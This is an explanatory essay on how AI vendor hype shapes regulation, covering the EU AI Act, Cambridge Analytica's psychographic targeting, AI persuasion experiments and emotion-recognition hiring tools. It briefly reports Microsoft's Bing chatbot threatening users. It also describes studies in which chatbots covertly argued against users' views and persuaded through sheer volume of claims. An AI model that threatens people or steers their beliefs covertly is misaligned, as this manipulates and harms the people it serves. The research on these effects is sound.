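# How Vendor Hype About AI Capabilities Has Shaped Regulation and Risk Perception

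## What vendor hype is and how it reaches lawmakers

Vendor hype about artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when companies that sell or license AI systems claim more than the evidence supports. Buyers, journalists and lawmakers act on these claims, and a government may ban a product, fund it or leave it alone based on what its seller said. Hype has been part of the field since it was named. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026), John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to attract attention and money for a summer workshop. A few years later, *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected an early computer to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

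### Hype, AI washing and validity

In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) considers a claim about an AI system's performance or abilities to be hype if it lacks support from experiment or rigorous theory. To count as support, a result must come from reproducible research and hold outside the original test, and the developer must describe it precisely. By this standard, a company whose model does well on a multiple-choice exam may report the score but may not claim that the model understands language.

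Whether a claim is hype also depends on the evidence available when the company makes it, so a claim can be hype when it is announced and later turn out to be true. In 2024, Thais listed the claim that language models can reason as an example of an unsupported claim, but there is far better evidence for it now than there was then.

AI washing, the commercial form of hype, means making false or exaggerated statements to customers or investors about a company's use of AI or what that AI can do. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of ScaleFactor, a startup that raised money by promising software that would replace small firms' accountants. Former employees said that dozens of accountants, in Texas and at an outsourcing office in the Philippines, did most of the work by hand. Some customers received books full of errors.

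Validity, which is separate from honesty, means that a system measures or predicts what its seller says it does. A system can be fast, consistent and even-handed between groups of people without being valid. Auditors of hiring software usually check that the selection rate for protected groups is at least 80 percent of the rate for others, a rule of thumb in US employment law. Raji and her co-authors point out that these auditors rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product. Some tasks are impossible, however good the engineering. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to predict "criminality" from a photograph of a face, and critics replied that a face contains no such property.

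Hype comes in three kinds of statement, and a lawmaker can check them to very different degrees.

A false claim about an existing product is the simplest kind of hype to check, because someone can test the product. Microsoft said in 2018 that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do. Outside researchers soon judged whole documents instead of single sentences and found that it did not.

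Buyers can't tell whether an untested claim is true. Hundreds of hospitals installed a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers later found that it missed most cases and raised many false alarms.

A forecast is harder to check, because it can't be tested when the company makes it. Listeners can only weigh the forecaster's reasoning, track record and interest in the outcome. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes an example from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He told a US Senate subcommittee that his company was building tools that could one day help with climate change and curing cancer, and added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things."

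*Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan policy brief (Coyne, 2026), warns public bodies that many vendor claims about what a product does now are really about what the vendor expects it to do later.

### From the laboratory to the hearing room

Thais's account of AI hype begins with researchers, while others tend to begin with marketing departments or the press. Researchers test systems on standard datasets that differ from the conditions in which people will use them, so the published results look better than the systems' later performance. Investors seeking quick returns then reward the better-looking results. Private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, eighteen times the 2013 figure. The Chinese company Baidu even cheated on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, to improve its marketing.

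Journalists come next in the chain, and those without technical training have little basis for questioning developers' claims. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, for example, described their game-playing program AlphaZero as "superhuman", and their chief executive compared it to a chess-playing alien. News coverage, along with a century of science fiction, shapes what the public expects of AI. Those expectations affect what regulators think they are regulating, what funders pay for and what developers try to build, and the cycle then repeats. Thais assembles this loop from other people's studies and does not measure any of the links. The loop is a good guide to where to look for the influence of hype, but it does not prove that a given press release led to a given law.

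LaCroix and his co-authors explain how a claim can become exaggerated as it spreads, without anyone lying, through a practice they call "glosslighting". They acknowledge that people often do it unintentionally. Many AI terms have both a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. An engineer may use "agent" for a program that generates text, calls other software and repeats until it meets a stopping condition, while other people take the word to mean somebody who acts on their own purposes. A company benefits from the everyday meaning and can retreat to the technical one if challenged.

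Leach studied how these claims reach legislators by coding the testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. A large share of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry. Leach finds that the senators repeated the industry's forecasts but dropped the caveats. Altman had described curing cancer as a future use of AI, but at the hearing after his, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, named it as one of AI's "enormously productive uses," which made it sound like a current one.

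The study is persuasive about the shared vocabulary but weaker on who learned it from whom. Leach pairs Senator Cory Booker with William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA because both said that the genie was out of the bottle. Booker said it at the first hearing, though, and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Leach also doesn't trace any of this language into a statute.

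The best example of a belief about AI's future ending up in a statute is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. It is essentially a product-safety law that places heavier duties on suppliers of AI systems for riskier uses. It bans a short list of uses, and those bans have been in force since February 2025.

Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses resembles a list of the algorithm scandals of the preceding years. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the bill was still being negotiated, and the draft had no category for a system with so many uses. Evidence of harm was scarce, and the people whom European policymakers consulted largely shared the leading developers' belief that more computing power would keep producing more capable models. The final text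 therefore presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. Researchers had observed that performance rose with computing power, but the threshold also relies on a forecast that performance would keep rising and that danger would rise with it.

Boine also rejects the view that OpenAI's talk of human-level AI was only a sales device, since most early staff joined because they believed in it. That is a fair correction, but a sincere claim can still be hype if there is no good evidence for it.

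### Critics who take the claims at face value

Critics of a technology can spread hype as well as its sellers. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a vendor's inflated claims and warns of the harms that would follow if they were true. His example, as Raji and her colleagues summarise it, was research on disinformation. Companies boasted that their recommendation software could steer what people bought and how they voted, and critics believed them and warned of the danger. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel was still complaining in 2024 that critical scholars prefer the newest hyped technology to the ones already doing damage.

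Raji and her colleagues see the same mistake across AI policy. They call it the "fallacy of AI functionality", the unspoken assumption that a deployed system works and that the only remaining questions are whether it is fair, explainable or open to abuse. They argue that weighing benefits against drawbacks makes sense for a product that works, but that one that doesn't work should not be on the market at all.

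To show how systems fail, they took a public repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself was at fault. They sorted the failures into four classes:

- The task is impossible, as with reading criminality from a face.
- The engineering is bad. Idaho built a formula for disability benefits after discarding two-thirds of its records as unusable.
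- The system fails once in use. Police in Las Vegas ran almost half of one year's facial-recognition searches on images unsuitable for the purpose.
- The seller misdescribes the product, as ScaleFactor did.

The collected failures show that whether AI works is an open question in hospitals, courts and benefit offices. They don't show how often AI fails, and the paper does not use them to estimate that. The idea has since reached official assessments. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints the classification and names misleading advertising as a possible source of risk.

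In 2022 Raji and her co-authors called fears of losing control of a very capable AI "extremely premature", reasoning that a system must work before it can work too well. They were judging the systems of the time. When a system does work, it is not a fallacy to assume so, and critics have to argue about its consequences.

Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, advises campaigners to criticize a system for failing to work rather than for its imagined power. Sharma's example is US Senator Jeff Merkley's worry that governments could use emotion-recognition software to identify dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. A law based on that fear might ban the software at protests, but it would not help a job applicant whom the same software had misjudged. It would also lend a senator's authority to the vendor's claim that the product can read emotions.

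Sharma concedes that frightening stories may move the public, and perhaps the government, and that proving a task impossible often means arguing over disputed scientific or philosophical questions. Fear may lead to a law sooner, but the law is likely to have the wrong scope.

### The cost of waiting for proof

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) think it would be a serious error for lawmakers to respond to all this by doing nothing until the evidence is in. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", alongside similar statements from recent debates on AI.

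They also argue that companies control much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

The tobacco comparison is limited because it relies on a case in which the alarm turned out to be right, and because tobacco companies played down what their product could do to people, whereas AI vendors often play up what theirs can do. Still, the underlying problem is real and has an older name, the Collingridge dilemma, which Boine applies to the AI Act. While a technology is young, nobody can foresee its effects well enough to write good rules, and by the time the effects are plain, the technology is too entrenched to change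 easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma," in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work and acting late may leave people exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that policy can draw on simulations and adversarial testing as well as on harm that has already happened.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who has to produce the evidence. Raji and Sharma want sellers to show that a product works. Casper and his co-authors do not want the public to have to prove harm before a government may demand information, and most of their proposals would require companies to document and disclose it. A legislature can require both. The remaining disagreement is about forecasts, which neither the company nor its critics can test.

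### Four ways a claim shapes the response

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency with the broadest remit, is largely responsible for policing false claims about products. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and to prove deception it only has to show that a claim is misleading, not that the seller meant to deceive. A related rule, called substantiation, requires companies to have adequate evidence for their claims before they advertise. The FTC has no jurisdiction over police departments or other government bodies.

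A capability claim can shape what a government does in four ways:

- Lawmakers believe the claim and fear it. Cambridge Analytica's profiling of voters was among the scandals that, on Boine's account, the drafters of the AI Act had in mind.
- Critics discredit the claim and lawmakers restrict the product. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, after campaigners attacked the science behind it.
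- Officials believe the claim and welcome it with money or lighter rules. Indiana signed a $1.4 billion contract to automate welfare decisions, and its governor stuck with the system as denials rose by 54 percent.
- A regulator punishes the claim itself as false. The FTC can take a company to court for selling an AI product that does not do what the advertisements promise.

Restricting a technology out of fear and welcoming it both depend on the vendor's claim being true. If the claim is false, the government has guarded against a capability that does not exist, or paid for one. Restricting a discredited product and punishing a false advertisement depend on the claim being wrong or unsupported, so somebody must have examined the evidence. Some cases are mixed, because a rule that began in fear may have a second justification that does not need the technology to work. For example, requiring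 consent before collecting people's data protects them whether or not the profiles built from it predict anything.

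## Psychographic targeting and Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a London company that sold data analysis to political campaigns, including Ted Cruz's and then Donald Trump's in the 2016 US presidential race. It was the public brand of an older group, SCL. Its selling point was psychographics, the sorting of people by personality and attitudes as well as by age, income or party. In March 2018 a former employee, Christopher Wylie, told the press that the firm had built its profiles on data from tens of millions of Facebook users, almost none of whom had dealt with it. The company closed that May.

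Regulators later showed that the firm had obtained and handled the data improperly. There is only poor evidence that its profiles swung the American election or the British vote to leave the European Union, though many people came to believe they had.

### From Facebook likes to political advertisements

Psychologists often describe personality by five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They measure these with questionnaires, which no campaign can get millions of voters to fill in. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described an alternative in its *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018). Academics at Cambridge University's Psychometrics Centre ran a personality quiz on Facebook and compared people's scores with the pages they had "liked". They claimed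 that as few as 68 likes could predict a person's traits, ethnicity and political affiliation with high accuracy.

Aleksandr Kogan, another Cambridge academic, built a similar app, and in 2014 his company contracted to sell the results to SCL. The method had five steps:

1. The app offered Facebook users a personality test, and SCL paid for US citizens to take it. About 320,000 people logged in with their Facebook accounts and did so.
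2. The app copied their likes and other parts of their profiles. It also copied the likes of their Facebook friends, unless the friends had changed their privacy settings. Facebook's estimate is that this reached up to 87 million people.
3. Kogan worked out which likes went with which test scores, then used the pattern to estimate the personalities of the friends, who had never taken the test.
4. SCL matched these estimates to its own records of American voters by name, date of birth and location. It ended up with predicted traits for about 30 million people, next to their addresses and voting histories.
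5. Software used the combined records to predict partisanship and other leanings, and grouped similar people into clusters. A campaign could then show each cluster an advertisement written for its type.

An error at any step carries over into the next. People misjudge themselves on tests, and their likes only roughly predict the answers they would have given. The last step, knowing which message will change the vote of a person with a given personality score, had the least science behind it, and a campaign would need that knowledge even if the score were perfect. Clarke (2020), in *How the Cambridge Analytica scandal unravelled*, found no established research on this.

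### The sales pitch

Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive, presented the method at the Concordia Summit in New York in September 2016. He said his company had surveyed hundreds of thousands of Americans and could now "predict the personality of every single adult in the United States of America". Fox 5 NY's *Can big data analysis swing a political election?* also reports that he claimed to hold 4,000 to 5,000 data points on each adult. A data point is a single recorded fact, such as whether somebody owns a car. In its marketing material, the firm put the figure at over 5,000 for each of 230 million adults.

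*Cloak and Data* (Kroll, 2018) describes a slide Nix used to show how this worked. He told the audience that the Cruz campaign could narrow the voters of Iowa down to one persuadable man, though the man on the slide lived in North Carolina. This man was very low in neuroticism, quite low in openness and slightly conscientious, so he would probably respond to a message about gun rights. He was also a registered Republican, which would have suggested the same message without any psychology.

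The firm's customers were less impressed than its audiences. The Cruz campaign had spent at least $4.4 million with Cambridge Analytica by the summer of 2015, partly for Ripon, an all-in-one program for managing voter data and canvassing. For months the firm's staff said Ripon was almost ready. Then, according to former Cruz staff, one of the firm's consultants admitted that Ripon did not exist and that he had resigned because he could not keep lying. The campaign still used the firm's psychological data in Iowa, where Cruz won, but its officials trusted the firm less and less. Staff on Ben Carson's rival campaign, another client, thought the firm was out of its depth at best.

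None of this hurt sales at first. After Trump's victory, Nix toured Australia, India, Brazil and Germany looking for political work, and another director compared receiving enquiries to drinking from a fire hose.

### What the Commissioner found

The ICO seized the firm's equipment in 2018 and spent more than two years examining it. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, reported the results in the ICO's final letter to Parliament (2020). Her staff had reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, and had tried to reconstruct from them what the company had done.

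They found a very large collection of personal data, most of it bought from ordinary commercial suppliers. The main sets that held facts about individuals in September 2015 were these:

| Data set | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
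| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million |

A person who appeared in all five data sets would have had about 4,130 data points, ten of them from the psychographic part, which Nix called the "secret sauce". At most 30 million people could have been in all five. The sets in the table total roughly 405 billion data points, or fewer than 1,800 for each of the 230 million adults in the brochure. Denham, who did not have a complete list of the data sets, concluded that the brochure's figure "may have been an exaggeration".

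SCL's analysts also relied mostly on free, widely used software libraries, trying different combinations of settings until they found the one that predicted best. Denham saw no proprietary technology in this work. Standard tools can work well, so this finding casts more doubt on the firm's claim to a special method than on whether the method worked.

Denham also found that the models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data the analysts had used to build them. That is an easy test, because a model can pick up quirks of those people. She wrote that the accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". Internal messages showed that some SCL staff doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between what the company told the public and what it was doing.

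Denham found that the company had not been involved in the EU referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave. The company appears to have done a little analysis of UKIP's membership list for the campaign group Leave.EU. The Facebook data that Kogan passed to the company could not have played a part, because it concerned American voters.

The evidence on American campaigns is less clear. Denham suspected that campaigns had used some of the Facebook data in 2016, and she found signs that the firm had applied similar personality models to data from the Republican National Committee. Her staff could not tell which data had gone into which campaign. Because they were investigating how the firm handled personal data, they could not settle whether its advertisements had changed any votes.

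### Harm that did not depend on the method

Much of what the firm and its partners did would have been wrong even if the profiles had been worthless. The people who took Kogan's test had accepted terms allowing access to their own and their friends' data. In the ICO's view, this was not properly informed consent, especially for the friends, and the terms did not make clear that the data might go to another company or how that company would use it. The app could collect birth dates, photographs and, from the test-takers, private messages. Facebook's rules barred apps from using such data commercially.

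The firm and its associates then handled the data carelessly. The ICO found copies in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers, with "little thought for effective security measures". Kogan had shared some of the data with Wylie's own company and with two universities. In April 2017 Nix signed a certificate telling Facebook that SCL had deleted everything. Staff ran deletion scripts around that time but were later unsure how well the scripts had worked.

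David Carroll, an American professor, used his right under UK law to ask SCL for the data it held on him. The company resisted, then ignored an order from the ICO, and a court fined it £18,000. Facebook paid a £500,000 fine, the most the ICO could impose under the law at the time. Nix accepted a seven-year ban on running British companies after an undercover film showed him offering to entrap politicians with bribes and honeypots. Denham (2020), in *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO's investigation*, said her office would also have sought to act against Cambridge Analytica's data practices if the company had still been trading.

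### Do personality-matched advertisements work?

The best-known evidence for psychographic targeting comes from cosmetics advertising. For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran Facebook advertisements for a British beauty retailer that reached about 3.1 million women. They selected one audience using likes typical of extraverts and another using likes typical of introverts, then showed each audience some advertisements written for its own type and some written for the other.

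Women who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as those who saw a mismatched one. Of the 1,576,505 women reached with a matching advertisement, 238 bought something, compared with 152 of the 1,553,488 reached with a mismatched one. That is 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women against 9.8, a difference of about five. Matching made no difference to how many women clicked.

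A second experiment, for a crossword app, produced 661 installations per 100,000 with matching and 507 without. Nearly all the gain came from people low in openness. Matz and her colleagues think their figures understate the method's effectiveness, because they targeted each person based on a single like.

The comparison also makes personality targeting look better than it should, because a campaign without it would send everyone its best general advertisement, not advertisements designed for people with the opposite personality. The team's third experiment came closer to that choice. They showed an introverted audience either a games company's standard advertisement or one written to suit introverts. The standard advertisement produced 324 installations per 100,000, and the tailored one produced 374.

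Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised the more basic objection in 2018 that these experiments were not properly randomised. Facebook's software chooses which members of an audience see an advertisement and favours those it predicts will respond. The women who saw the matching version may therefore have been more likely to buy to begin with. Matz and her colleagues replied that the software was very unlikely to explain their results. The objection still leaves the size of the effect in doubt, and a small bias would matter when the gains were five in 100,000.

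Votes are harder to influence than purchases. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigning and estimated that campaign contact and advertising in general elections had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. They found two exceptions. Contact months before an election could shift opinion, but the effect faded by polling day. Campaigns also had some success when an opponent held unusually unpopular positions and they had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. The second exception is the closest this research comes to what Nix was selling, although it involved identifying persuadable voters, not measuring neuroticism.

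*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports a later experiment on targeted advertising as a whole. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to remove political advertisements from some users' feeds for the last six weeks before the 2020 US election. For one group of Facebook users, they removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters. Neither change had a detectable effect on turnout, votes or opinions of Trump after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Most presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters, and their most common purpose was to raise money.

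The study cannot rule out larger effects earlier in a campaign or in a less polarised country, and it did not test personality targeting separately. But about 62 percent of the political advertisements that Facebook users would normally have seen used list-based targeting. If such targeting routinely changed minds, removing these advertisements from thousands of people's feeds should have had a detectable effect.

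### Tailored messages written by AI

Cambridge Analytica's staff would have had to write a separate advertisement for every type of voter. A language model can do that almost for free, and researchers have since tested whether this makes psychographic targeting viable.

Some studies find that political messages are slightly more persuasive when they match people's personalities. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, report small, consistent gains across four studies and calculate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. In a follow-up by the same group, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not eliminate the gain. Outside politics,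 *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports that more extraverted people would pay more for an iPhone when an AI-written advertisement had an extraverted message.

Other studies found no clear benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write messages tailored to people's demographic and political details. The messages were persuasive, but no more so than GPT-4's best untargeted message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points with AI-written arguments, but tailored arguments were not demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic message.

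The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2,490 people in Simchon's calculation would rate a message as persuasive on a five-point scale, but they have not changed their vote or necessarily their opinion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews this work and warns that what people think of a persuader often doesn't match what they later believe or do. The studies that found no effect from tailoring measured changes in opinion and compared the tailored message with a good general one.

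A 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues falls between the two camps. They used pretests and machine learning to choose the best existing advertisement for each person. This clearly beat other strategies on one of two policy issues, an immigration measure. But they found no evidence that using more than one personal characteristic helped, which casts doubt on the value of the 5,000 that Cambridge Analytica advertised.

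### Persuasion without a profile

AI can be very persuasive without knowing anyone's personality. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues analysed 91,000 persuasive conversations between people and chatbots. Personalisation made the chatbots slightly more persuasive. Using larger models, training them further for persuasion and telling them to supply information helped much more. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models changed political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements.

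*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were given paid time to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI and professional fundraisers tried to persuade people who had received a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a fundraiser raised it by about 7.

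The AI's advantage came from how many claims it made. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as debaters they had coached. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Among people the team contacted again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

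People had agreed to have these conversations, whereas Cambridge Analytica left behind a fear of companies steering people without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 people, some of whom brought their preferences from other AI services. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against one group's existing views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. Another group used a normal version and then had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

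The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero, though a broader index showed a small effect. The one open conversation moved support by 21 points. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to bring it up. The people with the most openings for the subject to come up heard more of the arguments but changed their minds no more than the rest. As a group, those exposed to the hidden persuasion were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

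Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be discreet, and a company could train a model to push harder. An effect of this size could matter in a very close election. Still, across the experiments, most of AI's persuasive power comes from long, fact-filled conversations that people choose to have, and adding a personality profile produces a small or undetectable gain.

### What the press and lawmakers responded to

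Journalists and conference organisers at first treated the firm's claims as an achievement. *Wired* named Nix one of its 25 "geniuses" of 2016, the same year he spoke at Concordia. After Wylie went public, much of the press still accepted the claims but now condemned the firm, a clear case of criti-hype. In the documentary *The Great Hack*, the firm's former business development director, Brittany Kaiser, said it had bombarded persuadable people until they voted for its candidate. Clarke notes that the film-makers did not check this, and quotes *The Economist*'s reviewer, who remarked that the company's bosses could have used it as a testimonial.

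Kevin Munger, a political scientist at Pennsylvania State University, told Clarke that many of his colleagues had long called Cambridge Analytica "snake oil". But the story of an all-powerful algorithm gave people an explanation for two results that had shocked them, and it drew attention away from better-founded complaints. The company worked in at least 68 countries, and the press gave far less coverage to its work in most of them.

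Belief in the power of psychographic targeting also shaped what technology companies and the public wanted. Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, announced that it would stop running political advertisements, saying that internet advertising could influence votes and so affect millions of lives. Allcott and colleagues report that by 2020, more than three-quarters of Americans thought it unacceptable for social media companies to use people's data to target political advertisements. Some presumably objected to the use of their data, whatever its effect.

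Regulators mostly acted on the misuse of data. The ICO's fines, audits and warning letters to British political parties all concerned how organisations had obtained or handled personal information, and none depended on whether the profiles worked.

The FTC's cases in the United States also did not require anyone to prove in court whether psychographics worked. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's charge that it had deceived users about their control over their own data, in breach of an earlier order. The FTC also brought a case against Cambridge Analytica and settled separately with Nix and Kogan. Its main charge was that Kogan's app had falsely told Facebook users that it would not collect their names or other identifying details. The FTC accused the firm of deceiving the people who took the test, but not the campaigns that bought its services.

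The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, rests on both grounds. Every political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and shows who paid for it and whether it was targeted. Online, advertisers may target people only with data that those people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or health.

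The consent rule would have outlawed the use of Kogan's data about users' friends, and like the labels, it is useful to voters whether or not targeting works. The regulation's preamble also states that targeting amplifies political messages and lets campaigns exploit people's vulnerabilities. This largely assumes that targeting is powerful, which helps to explain why the EU restricted it more tightly in political advertising than in commercial advertising, where there is better evidence that it works. Google and Meta responded by stopping the sale of all political advertisements in the EU, so campaigns there can no longer buy even untargeted ones from them.

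## Emotion recognition in hiring, schools and border control

Emotion recognition software assigns an emotion to a person based on their face, voice or pulse. Companies have sold it for screening job applicants and monitoring pupils, and the European Union funded a related system meant to detect lying travellers. The campaigners behind the EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education attacked the vendors' claims as bad science, whereas Cambridge Analytica's critics had often believed that company's claims. The law repeats the campaigners' argument.

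### From a face to a feeling

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, set out the usual design in *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024):

1. The software takes in a source, such as video, a voice recording or readings from a wearable device.
2. It extracts features. From a face these might be the position of the eyebrows, how wide the eyes are and whether the mouth is open.
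3. It compares the features with a large collection of examples that already carry emotion labels, and returns the label that fits best.

A classifier is a program that sorts things into labelled groups. Its developers usually report accuracy, meaning how often its output matches the labels. But a label only records what somebody thought a face expressed, or which emotion a researcher asked an actor to pose. If labellers mark every scowl as angry, a classifier that does the same will score 100 percent on scowls, even if some of the people were only concentrating.

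*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that particular facial expressions reveal particular feelings. It found that software is fairly good at detecting facial movements, the first half of the job. Its results match those of expert human coders more than 90 percent of the time when people pose in good light and face the camera. On everyday images in a 2017 competition, accuracy was below 83 percent.

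The second half, inferring a feeling from a facial movement, is much weaker. Barrett and her co-authors drew on a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22 percent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 percent depending on the emotion.

Barrett said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives the figure as 30 percent, and Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives it as about 35 percent. Even at the highest figure, a flawless scowl detector would miss about 65 percent of anger. It would also raise false alarms, because people scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache.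 Nobody knows how many false alarms to expect, since most studies don't report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion.

Researchers often show people a face and ask them to pick an emotion from a short list, which makes people seem to agree more than they do. Given other options, people call a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled". Westerners associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read it as a threat. A classifier trained on short-list labels reproduces the inflated agreement.

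Later research is consistent with this. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, actors responded to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions and portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, some emotions, including jealousy and regret, appear to have no distinctive facial expression.

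Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues, however, argued in the same journal that facial expressions carry meaning even if they don't match six basic emotions one to one, and proposed measuring voice, posture and head movements as well. Barrett and her co-authors think that many measurements of one person, taken in context, might eventually identify emotions. Sharma, following other critics, goes further than Barrett's evidence by treating emotion recognition as something AI can never do.

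Combining signals has helped somewhat with the related task of detecting lies. *Deception Detection Using Multimodal Machine Learning* (2025) reports its best results from a system that analysed the faces and voices of both people in an interaction. The system did better than those that used only one kind of signal, but its accuracy was still only 71 percent.

Vendors showed little of this doubt. Microsoft, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, described the emotions its software detected as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". It withdrew its emotion-reading feature in 2022.

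### HireVue's video interviews

HireVue sells software that records job applicants answering set questions on video. Employers can watch the recordings or have an algorithm assess them. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company said its assessments would reveal applicants' "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". It claimed to collect tens of thousands of data points from each interview and said facial expressions made up 10 to 30 percent of a score. Some universities trained students in how to look and speak for the software, according to a press report quoted in Language Log's *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI*.

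In November 2019, EPIC complained to the FTC that HireVue had deceived applicants by telling them it did not use facial recognition technology. EPIC pointed out that the FTC's definition of the term includes software that predicts emotions from a face. The deception charge did not concern HireVue's claim to measure emotional intelligence. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) listed HireVue's alleged failure to ensure its assessments were valid under unfairness, along with complaints about secret algorithms. Bloomberg Law reported that the FTC confirmed it had received the complaint but declined to say more.

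HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. It said, in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, that software had become so much better at analysing language that faces no longer added much. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 percent of a model's predictive power in most cases and 4 percent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The chief executive, Kevin Parker, said this contribution wasn't worth the public concern.

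The figures of a quarter of one percent and 10 to 30 percent of a score could both be correct, because they measure different things. Zuloaga said that what people say and what their faces do often align closely. If so, the face could count for a fifth of the score and still add almost no new information. An applicant whose expressions were unusual because of a disability or a different culture could lose marks, while the employer gained almost nothing.

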